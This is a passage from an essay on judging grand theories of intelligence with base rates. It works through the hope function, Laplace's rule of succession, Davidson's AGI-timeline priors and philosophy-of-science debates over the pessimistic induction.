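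The theories must also exclude one another, and grand theories often don't. Claims that two different principles are each *sufficient* for general intelligence can both be true, just as wings and balloons can both get something off the ground. The limit does apply to rival accounts of how the human neocortex learns, if each is meant to describe the only procedure the neocortex uses. It also applies to theories of the only route to general intelligence. Newell and Simon made such a claim when they called symbol systems necessary, and so does anyone today who says that no machine will be intelligent without one particular ingredient.

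### Rates that researchers have measured

Researchers can check how many smaller claims in machine learning hold up by rerunning the experiments. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google did this for proposed modifications of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They built many of the variants in the same software and trained them under the same conditions. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did help either were minor changes or had first been developed in the software the team was using, so some published gains may have depended on programming details rather than on the idea. The team mostly kept the settings that suited the original transformer, which may have put some variants at a disadvantage.

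In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University re-tested optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Researchers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Wen's team compared ten optimizers and tuned each carefully, because a new method can look better than an old one just because the old one was badly tuned. The fastest were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

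Even for new optimizers, the base rate depends on what counts as success. The best ones beat AdamW but didn't keep their advertised speed-up on larger models.

These rates are a reasonable prior for the next transformer modification or optimizer, but not for a grand theory of intelligence. The modifications were small changes to a method that already worked, and they could be tested with a few weeks of computation, whereas a grand theory usually replaces the method and has no agreed test. The rates do help in judging how much to trust a theorist's own results. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of correct theories and 40% of wrong ones would come with an impressive comparison run by the theorist. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and a prior of 5% rises only to about 10%. Now suppose an independent team repeats the comparison against a well-tuned rival, and that 80% of correct theories but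 only 5% of wrong ones would pass. If the theory passes, the ratio is 16 and the same prior rises to about 46%.

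## Does a run of failures make the next attempt less likely to succeed?

Suppose a historian lists 20 grand theories of intelligence, all of which failed. Whether the twenty-first is less likely to succeed than the first was depends on how the attempts are connected. A fair coin that has landed tails 20 times in a row still has an even chance of landing heads on the next toss. If one of the 21 keys on a ring must fit a door and 20 have failed, the last is certain to work. A sceptic needs a different kind of connection, one that makes earlier failures evidence against the next attempt. Such connections exist, but the strength of that evidence varies greatly between them.

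### Searching a finite list

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how people reason about a search like the one with the keys, except that the searcher may be looking in the wrong place. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put a missing letter in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how likely that it is in the next drawer?

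Each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere is equivalent to two more drawers. This gives ten equally likely places, eight of them in the desk. Each empty drawer rules out one place. After four empty drawers, six places remain and four of them are in the desk, so the letter has a 4/6 chance of being in the desk and a 1/6 chance of being in the next drawer.

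| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

This works for any number of drawers, *n*, and any starting chance that the letter is in the desk, *L*₀. Each drawer starts with a chance of *L*₀/*n*, so there are *n*/*L*₀ equally likely places in all. After *i* empty drawers, *n*/*L*₀ − *i* places remain, and *n* − *i* of them are in the desk. Dividing by the number of remaining places, and then multiplying top and bottom by *L*₀, gives:

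**chance that the letter is in the desk = *L*₀(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*₀)**

**chance that it is in the next drawer = *L*₀ / (*n* − *iL*₀)**

Bayes' rule gives the same figures. The odds that the letter is in the desk start at 4:1. The first four drawers are half as likely to all be empty if the letter is in the desk as if it is elsewhere, so finding them empty lowers the odds to 2:1, a probability of 0.67.

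The searcher should therefore become less confident that the item is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. Falk and her colleagues gave 61 students two problems each, some about the desk and some about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 students got the direction of both changes right, and none of them worked out the correct numbers. In about two-thirds of the answers, students treated one of the probabilities as fixed. One insisted that the probability for the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" The researchers suspect that the students had learned in statistics courses that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and applied this lesson to a case where past failures do carry information. Someone who says that every new theory of intelligence should be judged without regard to earlier failures also assumes that those failures carry no information.

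The students did better when the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. In one group, a third of the answers were correct, and in a larger group more than half were. But none of the 163 people in these groups went on to solve the bus problem, which has the same structure.

In the case of intelligence, each candidate theory is a drawer and the correct theory is the letter. The letter is outside the desk if no candidate is right, perhaps because nobody has thought of the right theory yet. Each failure makes it less likely that the right theory is among the candidates, but makes each remaining candidate more likely to be right. In this model, 20 failures would therefore raise the twenty-first theory's chance of being right, not lower it as a sceptic might claim.

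How much the failures matter depends on what share of the candidate theories they rule out. With 25 drawers and the same 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, finding 20 drawers empty raises the chance that it is in the next one from 3.2% to 8.9%. With 1,000 drawers, finding 20 empty raises that chance only from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 1,230, and the chance that the letter is in the desk falls only from 80% to 79.7%. In that case the next theory is very unlikely to be right because there are so many candidates, and it was almost as unlikely before anyone had tried one.

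The model assumes that the searcher never opens the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, her chance of finding the letter in the next drawer has fallen from 10% to 7.6%, because each failure makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk at all, and she can't rule out the drawers she has already searched. A field is in the same position if its researchers keep proposing old ideas under new names.

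The searcher may also overlook a letter that is there. If a search misses it half the time, the first drawer still has a 5.3% chance of holding the letter after one unsuccessful search, compared with 10.5% for each of the others. Neural networks were in roughly this position in the 1970s, less promising than the alternatives but not ruled out. Researchers had looked and found little, but with the computers they had, they could easily have missed what was there.

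### Repeated trials with an unknown success rate

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who transcribed and annotated the chapter by Falk and colleagues, applied its model to forecasts of AI by treating each year as a drawer. On this model, a forecaster may without contradiction become less confident that human-level AI will ever arrive but more confident that it will arrive next year. The desk has a last drawer, but nobody knows of a final year by which human-level AI must arrive if it is ever going to.

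Gwern's analysis loosely inspired a passage in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whose model sets no limit on the number of attempts. They imagined that each year the toss of a coin of unknown weighting decides whether AI arrives. If the chance were 10% per year, the 56 years without AI up to that point would have had a probability of about 0.3%, so they could nearly rule out that weighting. But a 1% chance per year fits the record well, and so does a chance of one in a million.

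Twenty failed theories in a row are fairly good evidence against a success rate of one in ten, but they can hardly distinguish a rate of one in 100 from one in 1,000. The probability of such a run is 12% if one theory in ten is right, 82% if one in 100 is right, and 98% if one in 1,000 is right.

We can get a single probability of success for the next attempt by averaging over the possible success rates. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

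One can derive the rule without calculus. Let *p* be a random number between 0 and 1, and let each trial draw another random number, succeeding if its number is below *p*. A run of *n* failures means that *p* is the lowest of *n* + 1 random numbers, which has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* failures followed by a success, the last draw must be the lowest of *n* + 2 numbers and *p* the second lowest, which has a probability of 1/((*n* + 2)(*n* + 1)). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of success after *n* failures:

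**1 / (*n* + 2)**

After 20 failures, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/22, or 4.5%. This is the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

The fall from 50% to 4.5% is so large almost entirely because the starting estimate was unreasonably high. Few people who know about research would give an untested theory of intelligence an even chance. A more sensible estimate might be 1%, as if one success had already been seen in 100 trials. Twenty more failures would make that one success in 120, or about 0.8%. The table shows how 20 failures change several starting estimates, each weighted as if it were based on one earlier success.

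| Starting chance | Chance after 20 failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 22 (4.5%) | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 (3.3%) | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 120 (0.83%) | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,020 (0.098%) | 2% |

Failures therefore mostly lower the estimates of people who began as optimists. A sceptic who gives the next theory a 1 in 1,000 chance may be right, but can't have got that figure from 20 failures. It must come from a belief that such theories were always very unlikely to succeed.

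### Davidson's forecast of AGI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed use of this approach. Davidson asked when AGI will arrive, not whether any theory of it is true, but the arithmetic of repeated failure is the same. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research effort and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

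Davidson first tried Laplace's rule, with each year as a trial, and got 20%. He rejected this because the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. These figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. With months as trials, the chance within ten years rises to 99%. Counting theories has the same problem, since including 80 obscure ones would lower Laplace's estimate from 1 in 22 to 1 in 102.

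His own method replaces the rule's hidden assumptions with explicit choices:

1. Choose when serious attempts began. He mainly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop.
2. Define a trial. It can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, or a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system.
3. Estimate the chance of success on the first trial from the record of comparable projects.
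4. Decide how firmly to hold that estimate, expressed as a number of imaginary successes. He prefers a number between 0.5 and 1.
5. Lower the estimate for each failed trial up to 2020, then combine the chances for the trials expected by 2036.

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/*N* and the number of imaginary successes is *v*, the chance after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). With a starting chance of 1 in 100 and one imaginary success, 20 failures lower the chance to 1 in 120, as in the table above. If the same starting chance were based on ten imaginary successes in 1,000 imaginary trials, 20 failures would lower it only to 1 in 102. If it were based on a tenth of a success in ten trials, they would lower it to 1 in 300.

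The most important choice is the probability of success assigned to the first trial. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes and calls all of the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Suggested chance of AGI in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
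| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Best data, but least informative |

He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. If each year counts as a trial, 64 failures lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Defining trials by research effort instead raises this to about 8%, and defining them by computing power raises it to about 15%, because both were growing fast and he expected many more trials by 2036. After combining the three and allowing an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

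The 64 failed years lowered the forecast only slightly. If the person in isolation had started at 1/300 and ignored them, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years would have been 5.1% instead of 4.2%. Someone who starts at 1/1,000 gets about 1.5%, almost entirely because of the lower starting point. Davidson concludes that a very low forecast has to rest on a belief, held even before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. He treats the failures mainly as a reason to doubt very early dates.

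One objection is that the chance of success changes from year to year. Nobody was about to build AGI in 1957, so nobody learned anything from the failure to build it that year. Davidson tested models in which AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, which makes early success much less likely and early failures weaker evidence against later success. When he kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same, requiring two breakthroughs raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%.

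The choice of comparable projects is harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, points out that choosing different reference classes changes the result greatly. Davidson himself thinks one could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. His method shows exactly where people disagree, but it can't settle whether AGI is more like a mathematical conjecture or a new energy source.

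Some of Davidson's assumptions now look too cautious. He considered two possible costs for the largest training run in 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. When he defined trials by computing power, these gave an 11% and a 20% chance of AGI by that year. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so OpenAI passed the lower figure about 13 years early. Davidson's overall forecasts are also low by current standards. According to Epoch AI, his combined model gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, using a somewhat different definition of AGI, implied about 40%.

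Much of this gap comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out. His model records only whether AGI has arrived, so a year in which AI systems learned to write working software counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing improved. Adding only the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2025 lowers his 8% estimate for 2036 to 4.6%, even though AI improved enormously in the meantime. A tally of failed theories has the same defect when it counts a theory whose machines keep improving the same as one whose machines stopped improving decades ago.

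### Failures with a common cause

A sceptic can make a stronger case by asking why the theories failed. Suppose they all came from one field and used the same methods, and nobody knows how good those methods are. Suppose also that the methods are equally likely to yield a correct theory 10% of the time or only 0.1% of the time. Before any attempt, the chance that a theory is right is the average of the two rates, about 5%.

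Twenty failures have a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if the methods are good, and 0.999²⁰, or 98%, if they are bad. Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the chance that the methods are good falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.98), or about 11%. The chance that the next theory is right is then 11% of 10% plus 89% of 0.1%, or about 1.2%.

| Failures so far | Chance that the methods are good | Chance that the next theory is right |
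|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

This is Laplace's calculation with two possible rates instead of every rate between 0 and 1. The failures matter much more to this reader than to someone who starts at 1%, because this reader considered a fairly high success rate a serious possibility, and the failures are evidence against it. If the reader had known that the rate was 5%, the 20 failures would not have changed their estimate.

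However many theories fail, the chance that the next one is right never drops below 0.1%, because even the bad methods sometimes work. If one of the 20 theories had been right, the chance that the methods are good would be 93%, and the chance that the next theory is right would be 9.3%. Whether the scaling hypothesis counts as a success is disputed, and counting it would raise the chance for a new theory produced by the same methods almost eightfold, provided that the theory is compatible with scaling.

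### Which model fits the history of AI?

The desk model fits best where a failure eliminates a definite candidate. Minsky and Papert's proof permanently ruled out the single trainable layer, which made every other design slightly more likely to succeed. The model also suits rival accounts of how the neocortex learns, if only one of them can be right. It fits the whole history of AI poorly because nobody has a list of the possible principles of intelligence, so nobody knows whether the field has tried most of them or hardly any.

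An outsider who can't tell one theory from another can reasonably treat them as repeated trials. Psychologists, engineers, mathematicians and neuroscientists have all proposed grand theories, and someone who knows only that these theories failed has little reason to treat the next one differently. But the trials were not equally informative, since some theories needed far more computing power than anyone had at the time. Davidson makes a similar correction when he considers the possibility that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. He weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduces the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to the equivalent of 139 to 220 modern years.

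The General Problem Solver and Cyc plainly failed for a common reason, as both depended on people to do much of the intelligent work in advance. Their failures are good evidence against another theory that relies on people in the same way, but much weaker evidence against a system that learns from examples. The early neural networks lacked computing power and a training method. Both are now available, so their failure hardly counts against a theory proposed today.

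The failures may also share a less visible cause, which is how researchers judge their own ideas. Dreyfus complained that they took success on easy tasks as a promise of success on hard ones. That habit could lead people to overrate a symbolic program, a neural network or a theory of the cortex equally. If it explains most of the failures, a new mechanism does little to make a theory more likely to succeed, because researchers chose it using the same kind of judgement.

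The common-cause model therefore gives the sceptic the best argument, but that argument is stronger against some new theories than others. The sceptic has to say what caused the earlier failures and give some reason to think the new theory shares that cause.

### What a theorist must show to claim independence

A new theory is independent of the earlier ones if learning how they turned out should not change one's credence in it. Using different mathematics does not by itself make a theory independent. If a programmer still has to formulate every problem, the theory shares the main weakness of the General Problem Solver.

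The theorist has to identify the common cause of the earlier failures and show, in a way others can check, that it doesn't apply to the new theory. If the cause was reliance on hand-written knowledge, a working system that acquires its own knowledge would be good evidence. If the cause was generalising from easy tasks, the theorist needs results on hard tasks that somebody else chose.

Suppose the theorist fully convinces the reader that the theory came from new methods whose quality is unknown. If the reader again gives even odds to success rates of 10% and 0.1%, the chance that the theory is right rises from 1.2% back to about 5%. If the reader is only half convinced, the chance is the average of the two, about 3%. But if the methods are new, the field's past successes don't count in the theory's favor either, so any credence above the 5% at which the first theory started has to come from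 evidence that the theory is right.

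## What has philosophy of science concluded about arguing from past failures?

Philosophers have long argued about whether the failure of past scientific theories is a reason to doubt present ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, public intellectuals in Paris in the 1890s, led by Ferdinand Brunetière and Leo Tolstoy, claimed that scientific theories are short-lived and that science can at best predict events without revealing what the world is like. The modern version of this argument, the pessimistic induction, concludes that present theories are probably false because most past ones were. It argues against scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed theories are typically at least approximately true.

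### Laudan's list

Realists usually rely on Hilary Putnam's 1975 no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of twelve theories and theoretical entities that scientists used successfully but later gave up.

Some theories have produced correct results while assuming things that don't exist. Caloric, for example, was an invisible fluid that was supposed to be heat. Newton's calculation of the speed of sound was about 15% too low, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in caloric, corrected it by accounting for how air warms when a sound wave compresses it. His correction was right, although caloric doesn't exist. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light assumed an ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. The theory implied that a bright spot should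 appear in the middle of a round object's shadow. A critic thought this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Physicists dropped the ether but kept Fresnel's equations.

Laudan claimed that for every highly successful past theory whose basic entities we still believe in, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose entities we now reject. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out the argument like this:

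1. Assume that success is a reliable test of truth.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Most past theories are then false, because they differ from today's in important ways.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable test of truth.

Laudan used theories that were successful but later rejected to question how strongly a theory's success supports its truth. A sceptic about AI mostly points to theories that never had much success. Neither the General Problem Solver nor Cyc, for example, produced anything like the bright spot that Fresnel's wave theory of light correctly predicted. Past failures in AI may still lower the prior for a new theory of intelligence, but Laudan's argument does not show that they should.

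### Two charges of fallacy

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that realists need not dispute Laudan's history, because his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Lewis counts success as a reliable test of truth if false theories seldom succeed and true ones seldom fail. Laudan looked only at theories that succeeded, and most of these can be false even if the test is reliable.

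The table below uses invented numbers to compare two periods. In both periods, nine in ten true theories succeed and one in twenty false ones do. The periods differ only in how many true and false theories scientists propose.

| Period | True, successful | True, unsuccessful | False, successful | False, unsuccessful | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 9 | 1 | 54 | 1,026 | 14% |
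| Present | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 95% |

In the past period, six successful theories are false for every one that is true, which is the ratio Laudan claimed. Yet success is exactly as good a test of truth as in the present period. Most successful theories are false only because scientists proposed so many false ones. To show that success is a bad test, Laudan would have to know how many false theories were unsuccessful. The 54 false theories that succeeded are 5% of all false theories if another 1,026 were unsuccessful, but half if only another 54 were.

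The history of AI supplies mainly unsuccessful theories, which Laudan left out of his list. If the theories behind the General Problem Solver and Cyc were false, their lack of broad success is what we would expect if success were a good test of truth. A sceptic who adds them to the list therefore makes success look like a better sign of truth. This depends on what counts as success, though. Several false theories of intelligence came with an impressive early demonstration, but good performance across a wide range of tasks has been much rarer.

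In 2002, Marc Lange raised a different objection, that a long list of discarded theories could come from a single area of science where theories are often replaced. Saatsi illustrates this with a company's board of ten directors that has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. A new director can't infer that most of the board will be gone within a year, because one seat may have changed hands 240 times while the other nine directors stayed. Lange calls this kind of inference the turnover fallacy. To avoid it, a pessimist has to show that at most times in the past, most of the theories accepted *at that time* were false.

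The objection that past failures are concentrated in a few fields protects well-established theories in other parts of science, but it does little to defend a new grand theory of intelligence. If theories of intelligence account for many of those failures, there is more reason to doubt the next one.

Saatsi defends Laudan against both critics. Laudan concludes that success is an unreliable test of truth. This could be correct even if no current theory is ever replaced, so the turnover fallacy doesn't undermine it. Saatsi argues against Lewis that nobody can say which theories belong among the false and unsuccessful ones. They might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything in the journals, or more. He also thinks the link between success and truth should not depend on how many bad ideas people happen to publish.

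Saatsi is right that this group has no clear boundary, and a historian deciding whether to include 80 obscure theories of the mind faces the same difficulty. But the number of bad ideas does matter. If a million people guess next year's share prices, some will be right by luck, so a correct guess is weaker evidence of skill than if only ten people had tried. Saatsi himself allows that enough false theories would undermine the no-miracles argument.

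He also describes a stronger version of the pessimistic induction, which concludes that any given successful current theory is probably false. This version also assumes that current theories do not differ from past ones in any feature that could help explain their success. A theorist who claims independence from the earlier failures in AI is disputing the corresponding assumption about theories of intelligence.

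### Wholesale and retail arguments

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use Lewis's point against both realists and anti-realists. Colin Howson made a similar criticism of the no-miracles argument in 2000. Even if false theories seldom succeed, a successful theory may still be false if true theories are rare enough. Both sides therefore need to know what share of all candidate theories is true. A realist who could find this out independently would not need the no-miracles argument, and one who assumes that the share is high assumes what the anti-realist denies.

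Magnus and Callender call these arguments wholesale because they are about all or most of the theories in mature science. They expect more from retail arguments, which are about particular things such as atoms or neutrinos. Physicists came to accept atoms because of Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski's theory of Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid) and Jean Perrin's experiments in 1908. They did not rely on how often atomic theories turn out to be true. Max Planck, once a forceful opponent of atoms, was among those who changed their minds.

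Retail arguments can use base rates too, as long as people can measure those rates. Before physicists could claim to have found the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, they had to know how often other collisions produce similar traces. They worked this out using well-tested theories of those collisions.

An anonymous referee objected that any retail argument can become a wholesale one. For example, one could argue that whatever features made it reasonable to believe in atoms justify belief in any theory that shares them. Magnus and Callender reply that the list of features common to good retail arguments may be too long and messy to be useful. They also admit that wholesale and retail arguments differ in degree.

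"We have heard this before" is a wholesale argument because it judges grand theories as a group, even though it covers only one subject. On Magnus and Callender's view, a sceptic should instead ask whether the proposed mechanism does what its author claims. That is sensible advice for someone with time to study the theory, but a funder with 200 proposals still has to decide which ones to read, and even a reader who studies the details needs a prior.

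Their pessimism about base rates also applies less well to theories of intelligence than to theories in physics. They compare truth to a disease that never produces symptoms, because once a theory has passed every available test, nothing further reveals that it is true. But if a theory says how to build a general intelligence, someone can eventually build the machine and see whether it works. People could therefore learn the base rate for such theories in time, though they cannot yet agree on a single success.

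### A random sample of theories

Moti Mizrahi thinks the pessimists have misjudged the history. Ludwig Fahrbach had pointed out that scientists gave up every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when only about 5% of all scientific work to date had been done. In *The pessimistic induction* (2013), Mizrahi argued that the list is no basis for a generalisation and drew a random sample instead. He searched Oxford dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of modern science, for the word "theory", and picked 40 of the 124 instances at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of these theories. Including those still under debate raises the figure to 27%.

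The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) quotes these figures and welcomes the attempt, but points out several weaknesses. Three of the four books describe current science, so they probably leave out most discarded theories. Recent theories have had less time to run into problems. The debate about realism is usually about fundamental theories, and many theories in the sample may not be fundamental.

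A later paper, Mizrahi's *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, repeated the exercise with the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". This search found 1,046 entries. Of 40 chosen at random, he classed 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and 5 as debated.

This sample is even less suited to the question. Most of its entries are things, such as enzymes and molecules, rather than theories. Five of the 32 accepted entries are ions, counterions, ion pairs, radical ions and the ion atmosphere, which are not really five separate successes. Jumping genes are listed as debated, although biologists accepted them decades ago, so not every mistake favours Mizrahi's conclusion. He measured, roughly, how many of the terms in reference books scientists still use.

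The same method would make AI's record look better than it is. A researcher searching a modern textbook would find means-ends analysis and the perceptron and class both as accepted because students still learn them, although neither turned out to be enough for general intelligence. Picking entries at random prevents a researcher from choosing convenient ones, but it can't correct a bias in what the textbook includes.

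### Theories nobody has thought of

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they have considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the day equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

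One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass that part's features on to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same hereditary material, which the parent merely passes on. This idea could have explained the same resemblances, and it is much closer to modern genetics.

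Because of this problem, the best available theory may still be unlikely to be true. Suppose someone gives the best theory of intelligence a 5% chance of being right, two rivals 2% and 1%, and theories that nobody has proposed the remaining 92%. The best theory is more than twice as likely as its nearest rival, but if experiments refute both rivals and reveal nothing else, its chance rises only to 5/97, or about 5.2%. If the three theories had instead started at 50%, 25% and 15%, leaving 10% for theories nobody has proposed, the same refutations would raise the best one from 50% to 83%. To reduce a large share for unknown theories, the new theory's author needs results that would be surprising if the true theory were one nobody had proposed.

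Newell and Simon's 1975 argument from the absence of specific rivals had a similar weakness, although people had already thought of the neural networks they left out. Ignoring an alternative weakens an argument by elimination just as much as failing to think of it.

A realist can answer that far more people are now looking for alternatives. Fahrbach estimated in 2011 that half of all scientific work had been done in the previous 15 to 20 years. This growth should help where researchers explore in many directions, but it helps less in AI, where most now work on variants of neural networks.

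### A prior from a field's record

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way around the missing base rate in 2018. Nobody can directly observe how many theories in a field are true, so they calculate a minimum from how many made successful predictions, which people can observe. *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström 2025) explains and defends their argument.

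Let *T* mean that a theory is approximately true and *S* that it makes successful predictions. *P*(*S*|*T*) is then the probability that a true theory succeeds, and *P*(*S*|¬*T*) the probability that a false one does. The argument runs as follows:

1. Count the theories that scientists in the field have tested, *n*ₑ, and those that succeeded, *n*ₛ. The success rate is *R* = *n*ₛ/*n*ₑ.
2. Treat the new theory as a random pick from the field, so that its own chance of success is *R*.
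3. Every success comes from either a true theory or a false one, so *R* = *P*(*S*|*T*)*P*(*T*) + *P*(*S*|¬*T*)(1 − *P*(*T*)).
4. Solve this for *P*(*T*), the prior probability that the new theory is true.

**_P_(_T_) = (_R_ − _P_(_S_|¬_T_)) / (_P_(_S_|_T_) − _P_(_S_|¬_T_))**

The denominator cannot exceed 1, so *P*(*T*) is at least *R* − *P*(*S*|¬*T*). If a false theory's probability of success is below some small number *k*, the prior must be above *R* − *k*. Someone who accepts the assumptions therefore cannot choose an arbitrarily low prior.

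Once the new theory itself succeeds, its probability rises to *P*(*S*|*T*)*P*(*T*)/*R* by Bayes' rule. The table assumes that true theories always succeed and that 5% of false ones do.

| Success rate in the field | Chance that a new theory is true | Chance after it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | 39% |
| 10% | 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 16% | 79% |
| 50% | 47% | 95% |

Even in a field where nine in ten theories fail, a theory that succeeds can therefore be more likely true than false. This holds whenever the field's overall success rate is more than twice the success rate of its false theories.

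The result holds only if true theories usually succeed and false ones rarely do. The field must also have tested enough theories for its success rate to be informative, and we must know nothing about the new theory that sets it apart from the others in the field.

False theories may succeed more often than realists assume. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) attributes the predictive success of Paul Drude's 1900 theory of electrons in metals to errors that cancelled out. Drude treated the electrons as an ordinary gas, so he overestimated their heat capacity by a factor of about a hundred and underestimated the square of their typical speed by about the same factor. He multiplied the two to calculate how well metals conduct heat compared with electricity, so his answer was roughly right.

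Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, adds that scientists discard obviously poor theories before testing them, so the false theories that remain are better than average and more likely to succeed. Dyck therefore thinks it far from obvious that a field's success rate is more than twice that of these false theories. He also warns against measuring success only among a field's best theories, because they count as the best only because they succeeded. Both points apply to grand theories of intelligence, since people mostly remember the ones that had a plausible mechanism and a good demonstration.

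Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, doubts that a field's record is evidence about a newcomer. Nyström quotes his example of weather forecasters in ancient Greece. Even if a few had been somewhat successful, Boge sees no reason to expect the same of an unknown forecaster merely because she also talks about the weather. Her methods and connections to the others would matter.

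Nyström replies that when we know nothing else about the newcomer, each earlier success is evidence that the whole group has a higher success rate, and therefore that she is more likely to succeed, since she belongs to the group. Anyone who treats her differently has to say what sets her apart. This is a good reply, but someone who has read a new theory of intelligence knows more about it than which group it belongs to, and may be able to say exactly how it differs from Cyc.

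Boge's other challenge concerns fields whose successful theories contradict one another. For example, one successful model of the atomic nucleus assumes strong interactions where another treats them as negligible. Suppose a field's theories fall into ten equally large groups, and at most one group can be true. A new theory then has at most a 10% chance of being true. But if half of the field's theories succeed and only 5% of false ones do, the formula puts that chance at 47%. Nyström accepts that these results contradict each other but argues that the 5% figure is too low. If at most 10% of theories are true and half succeed, at least 44% of the false ones must succeed. The formula still holds, but success in such a field is poor evidence of truth.

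### Applying the formula to intelligence

If none of 20 grand theories of intelligence has succeeded, *R* is zero and the minimum prior, *R* − *k*, is below zero, so the prior can be arbitrarily low. Laplace's rule instead gives a rather generous success rate of 4.5%, but the prior then depends heavily on how often false theories succeed (*k*). If 1% of them do, a new theory has a 3.6% chance of being true, and success would raise this to 79%. If 4% do, the chance is 0.6%, and success would raise it only to 12.5%. Twenty failures are too few to show which of these rates is more accurate.

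The assumption that true theories succeed is also doubtful in AI, because a correct theory may not succeed until computers are fast enough, which could take decades. If 30% of true theories and 1% of false ones have succeeded so far, the same 4.5% success rate implies that a new theory has a 12% chance of being true.

Someone also has to define the field, which is the reference class problem again. Nyström acknowledges that people can dispute what counts as a theory, a success or a field, but thinks a rough range for *R* may be enough.

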